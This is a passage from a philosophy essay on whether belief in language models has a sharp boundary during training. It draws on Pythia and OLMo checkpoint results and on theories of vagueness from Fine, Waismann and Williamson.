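Even a jump at a more suitable point would show that belief has a sharp boundary only if "belief" names a kind of internal organisation. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues that belief is a fragile category, meaning that independent ways of detecting beliefs give conflicting results. For example, people's stated beliefs often conflict with their results on implicit association tests, which measure attitudes by reaction times. By contrast, density, melting point and resistance to acid all pick out the same metal as gold. Tests of language models also conflict, as when a model playing a historical character defends a claim that a truth probe marks as false.

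*How Beliefs are like Colors* distinguishes the beliefs that people ascribe to each other in ordinary life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. It gives a dispositionalist account of ordinary belief, so a sudden internal change would matter only as far as it changed the believer's dispositions. The scientists' kind of belief might then have a sharp boundary while ordinary belief had none.

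The word "belief" may also cover several natural kinds. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023) propose in *The Puzzle of Belief* that people can believe something in importantly different ways, each with its own cluster of properties, and that psychologists can discover these clusters by experiment. If a network acquired two of these clusters at different times, both cut-offs would be natural. On Lewis's theory, "belief" would then refer to one of the two kinds only if usage favoured it, and would otherwise be indeterminate between them.

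The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues in *Unreal Beliefs* that beliefs exist but do not form a natural kind. Tadeusz Zawidzki replies that belief could be a natural kind without being a kind of mechanism in the brain. Beliefs might instead be commitments. Someone who says the shop is open commits herself to that claim, and others can hold her to it. Zawidzki thinks such commitments are inevitable wherever a population uses language to coordinate. This is a reasonable defence of belief as a natural kind, but it doesn't support the argument from jumps, because whether a chatbot has commitments depends at least partly on how people treat it, and that doesn't have to change between two updates.

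The argument therefore works best for a representationalist, though even she may have a problem if she is a functionalist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that functionalists characterise mental states by their causal roles. A state can fill a causal role partly or unreliably, so belief may lack the kind of sharp boundary that having 79 protons gives gold.

### The size of a single step

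Whether a change is sudden depends on the scale at which we look at it. Pythia-6.9B's memorisation score rose by 0.236 between updates 1,000 and 3,000. This looks like a jump on a graph of all 143,000 updates, but the average rise was about 0.00012 per update, which is too small to notice.

This average doesn't show that the rise was even. It would be the same if one update had raised the score by 0.2 and the other 1,999 had done almost nothing. The updates also have different learning rates. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the learning rate of Pythia models increases for the first 1,430 updates, so it peaks inside the interval.

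Testing the public checkpoint at update 2,000 would help only a little. If the score never falls, the present data allow a single update to raise it by as much as 0.236. The extra checkpoint could at best halve that limit to 0.118, because at least half the rise must lie on one side of it. To show that no update raised the score by more than 0.01, a researcher would need at least 24 intervals, or a checkpoint about every 83 updates, and even this would be enough only if the checkpoints divided the rise almost evenly. If the score can also fall, she would have to test the network after every update, because a large rise and a large fall between checkpoints could cancel out.

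She would also need a finer measure, because the score counts each fact as either memorised or not. In a test of 1,000 facts, the score could change only in steps of 0.001, more than eight times the average change per update, so it would jump however smoothly the network changed. She could avoid this by measuring the probability of the correct word for each fact. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) shows that in Pythia, a strict measure based on whether the model can reproduce 32 tokens of a passage exactly lagged behind the gradual learning of individual tokens, much of which took place before update 20,000.

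If she does all this and finds a single update at which the probabilities change a great deal, she can still divide that update into smaller steps by mixing the parameters before and after it. There are always more networks between two neighbours in the series. Chemical elements are different, because no atom has more protons than platinum's 78 and fewer than gold's 79.

The defender's best reply is that natural divisions don't have to be perfectly sharp. In the standard theory of phase transitions, only infinitely large systems have true discontinuities. The change from water to ice in a glass is only very steep, but ice is still a clear example of a natural kind. So a steep change in a network could be a natural boundary too.

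This seems right, but it means giving up the claim that the boundary is perfectly sharp, because a steep change narrows the borderline region without removing it. If the reorganisation of Pythia-1.4B took the whole interval from update 256 to update 512, it covered less than 0.2% of the run. Someone could still build a sorites argument one update at a time from update 256, and each step would be about as tempting as a one-hair step in the argument about baldness.

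### Several jumps instead of one

The capacities that count towards belief may also jump at different times. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. In OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the changes came in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Its accuracy hardly improved after that, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens.

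Other capacities develop at different points in training. The table converts tokens to updates at Pythia's batch size. The models differ in size, so it gives only a rough order.

| Change in Pythia models | Approximate updates |
|---|---|
| Grammar accuracy goes from chance to over 90% | 60 to 1,900 |
| Loss on passages the model will memorise separates from loss on others | 256 for one group of passages, 1,000 for another |
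| Share of facts completed correctly goes from 0.006 to 0.242 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Truth probe's AUC first exceeds 0.75 | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on invented facts is a clearer example because it changed abruptly twice. It memorised the facts by update 1,000 and acquired a truth signal at about update 7,500. If the meaning of "belief" doesn't determine which change marks the start of belief, the network was a borderline case throughout the updates in between.

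With more capacities, there are more possible starting points for belief. Suppose k capacities each appear at a single update, at times τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τₖ, and a believer needs "enough" of them. For each m from 1 to k, one precisification of "enough" requires at least m capacities and so puts the boundary at τₘ. On a supervaluationist view, "the network has beliefs" is false before τ₁, true from τₖ onwards, and neither true nor false in between.

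This would be an unusual sort of vagueness. Fine invents a similar predicate, by which a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 and 15, so they are borderline cases. Fine counts the predicate as vague because its meaning is incomplete, but nobody could use it to construct a convincing sorites paradox, since the definition shows that the status changes between 12 and 13 and again between 15 and 16. Staggered jumps would likewise leave "belief" with borderline cases, but tolerance would plainly fail at every jump.

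The defender of a sharp boundary could argue that the capacities have a common cause. Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to hold together. Members of a biological species share most of their traits because they share ancestors and interbreed. If one mechanism produces all the capacities relevant to belief, its appearance could be the natural boundary even if its effects take time to show. The small network provides some support for this, since its truth signal depends on facts it has already memorised. But the network can memorise facts without developing the signal, as it did when every training text was truthful. If the capacities occur together only under some training conditions, other conditions will produce networks with some of the capacities and not others, and usage leaves open whether those networks have beliefs.

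### Clear cases at every size

Networks can divide sharply into those that have a capacity and those that lack it, even if the capacity doesn't appear at a particular size. In the experiments with random seeds, networks of the same size often fell into two groups, one that could add long numbers and one that couldn't. If belief were like this, every finished network might clearly have beliefs or clearly lack them, but belief wouldn't begin at any particular number of parameters.

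The defender can accept this. Weight doesn't determine whether a ten-gram lump is gold or pyrite, but that doesn't show that gold lacks a sharp boundary. On this reply, philosophers who look for the boundary of belief in model size have chosen the wrong dimension. A better candidate is the procedure a network has learned, such as the correct rule for forming questions.

This reply defends sharpness well against the evidence from seeds, but it doesn't turn that evidence into an argument for sharpness, because the two groups consist of finished networks. Every network that ended up able to add started with random parameters and couldn't. It must have gained the ability during training, and results for finished networks don't show how long that took. Training might usually leave a network either clearly able or clearly unable to add, even if every successful network spent thousands of updates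 somewhere in between.

### Borderline cases that nobody has built

Suppose the crossing is also always fast, so fast that every network ever saved is a clear case. "Has beliefs" could still be vague. Fine calls a predicate extensionally vague if it has borderline cases, and intensionally vague if it could have them. In a world where every man had either a full head of hair or none at all, "bald" would have no borderline cases. But the word would still mean what it does now, so it would be intensionally vague.

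Fine compares this distinction to one that Friedrich Waismann drew in 1945 between vagueness and what he called open texture. Waismann thought that "heap" is vague because its use fluctuates. "Gold" isn't vague in this sense, but its definition can't cover every case that might turn up. He imagined a substance that passed all the chemical tests for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. The existing use of "gold" wouldn't determine whether the word applied to this substance.

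How close the two distinctions are is debatable. Fine says that Waismann's has epistemic overtones that his own lacks. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and that he is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. "Mother" is a useful test case. One woman can now provide the egg, a second give birth and a third raise the child. Speakers three centuries ago had no reason to decide which of them would be the mother, because one woman nearly always did all three. It was hardly because "mother" shaded off gradually like "bald".

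"Belief" may be more like "mother" than "bald" in this respect. In people, fluent speech, memory for facts, sensible action and conscious experience usually occur together, so speakers have rarely had to say which of them belief requires. Language models produce fluent speech but lack at least some of the others. Whether they have beliefs would therefore remain an open question even if each capacity appeared in a single update.

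We can also build in-between networks. Anyone with two saved checkpoints from one run can average their parameters. Even the number of layers, which looks like the nearest thing in a network to a number of protons, can in effect be varied gradually, because each layer of an ordinary transformer adds its output to a running total. In a three-layer network, multiplying the third layer's output by 0 in effect leaves two layers, multiplying it by 1 leaves the original three, and multiplying it by any number in between gives an intermediate network. Many networks built in these ways will work badly, and a broken network isn't automatically a borderline believer. But we can infer very little about the models developers could build from a gap among the ones they happen to have trained.

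The best reply is that nearly every word could have borderline cases in a strange enough world, including "gold" on Waismann's view. If such possible cases were enough to make a word vague in any interesting sense, no word outside mathematics would be precise. So a sharp division among actual networks would be as sharp a boundary as a natural kind can have.

This is convincing for cases as remote as Waismann's radioactive gold, but less so for networks that a student could make in an afternoon. Similarly, even if every man had either a full head of hair or none, someone could easily produce a borderline case of "bald" by plucking out some of a man's hair.

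### What a discovery would mean for epistemicism

Epistemicists think that "belief" has a sharp boundary, but they expect that nobody can find it. If researchers did find it, epistemicists would seem to have been wrong to expect that, even though they were right that the boundary exists.

If a sudden reorganisation fixed the boundary of belief, Williamson could say that "belief" had turned out not to be vague at that point. His explanation of why we can't know where a vague term's boundary lies involves the claim that vague terms are unstable, as Mahtani (2004) points out in *The instability of vague terms*. Semantic plasticity predicts that small changes in how we use a vague term would slightly shift its meaning, but a natural division would prevent those shifts. If English speakers had been a little more reluctant to call things gold, the word would still have picked out the element with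 79 protons. "Belief" would be stable in the same way, so Williamson's reason for thinking its boundary unknowable wouldn't apply.

Mahtani notes that several theorists reject the claim of instability. She argues that anyone who uses this against Williamson misunderstands the structure of his explanation, though her own analysis leads to a different objection.

A discovery would also change the status of the doubtful networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. The cases had seemed impossible to decide only because the detectives lacked the right evidence. The network at update 20,000 might be similar. It would then have been a relative borderline case all along, and a supervaluationist who had called "it has beliefs" neither true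 nor false would have mistaken a lack of evidence for a gap in the meaning of "belief".

One version of epistemicism rules out such a discovery. The encyclopedia's article on the sorites paradox describes Delia Graff Fara's view that the boundary of a vague word moves with the speaker's interests, in a way that keeps the speaker from ever finding it. A reorganisation at a particular update doesn't move with anyone's interests, so it could be the boundary of a word only if that word wasn't vague in Fara's sense.

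All this assumes that researchers could recognise the boundary. If they found that a network reorganises itself at update 31,416, they would still need to show that "belief" refers to this reorganisation. The same article raises this difficulty for epistemicism in general. On Williamson's view, some function determines a word's boundary from how people use the word, but to check whether we had found the right function, we would already need to know where the boundary is.

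Researchers who announced that belief begins at the reorganisation might also be changing the subject without noticing, by giving an old word a new definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a question that no research could answer: whether a surgeon who removes one head from a two-headed man has decapitated him. A confident speaker could announce that "decapitate" means "remove a head", and other people might go along with it, but they would be using the word in a new sense.

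We can tell the difference with "gold" because speakers accept correction. A woman who learns that her ring is pyrite admits that it was never gold. Suppose a neuroscientist told her that her best friend's brain lacks the organisation that other believers share, although the friend talks and acts as she always has. If the woman then saw her friend reach for an umbrella, she would probably still think her friend believed it was raining.
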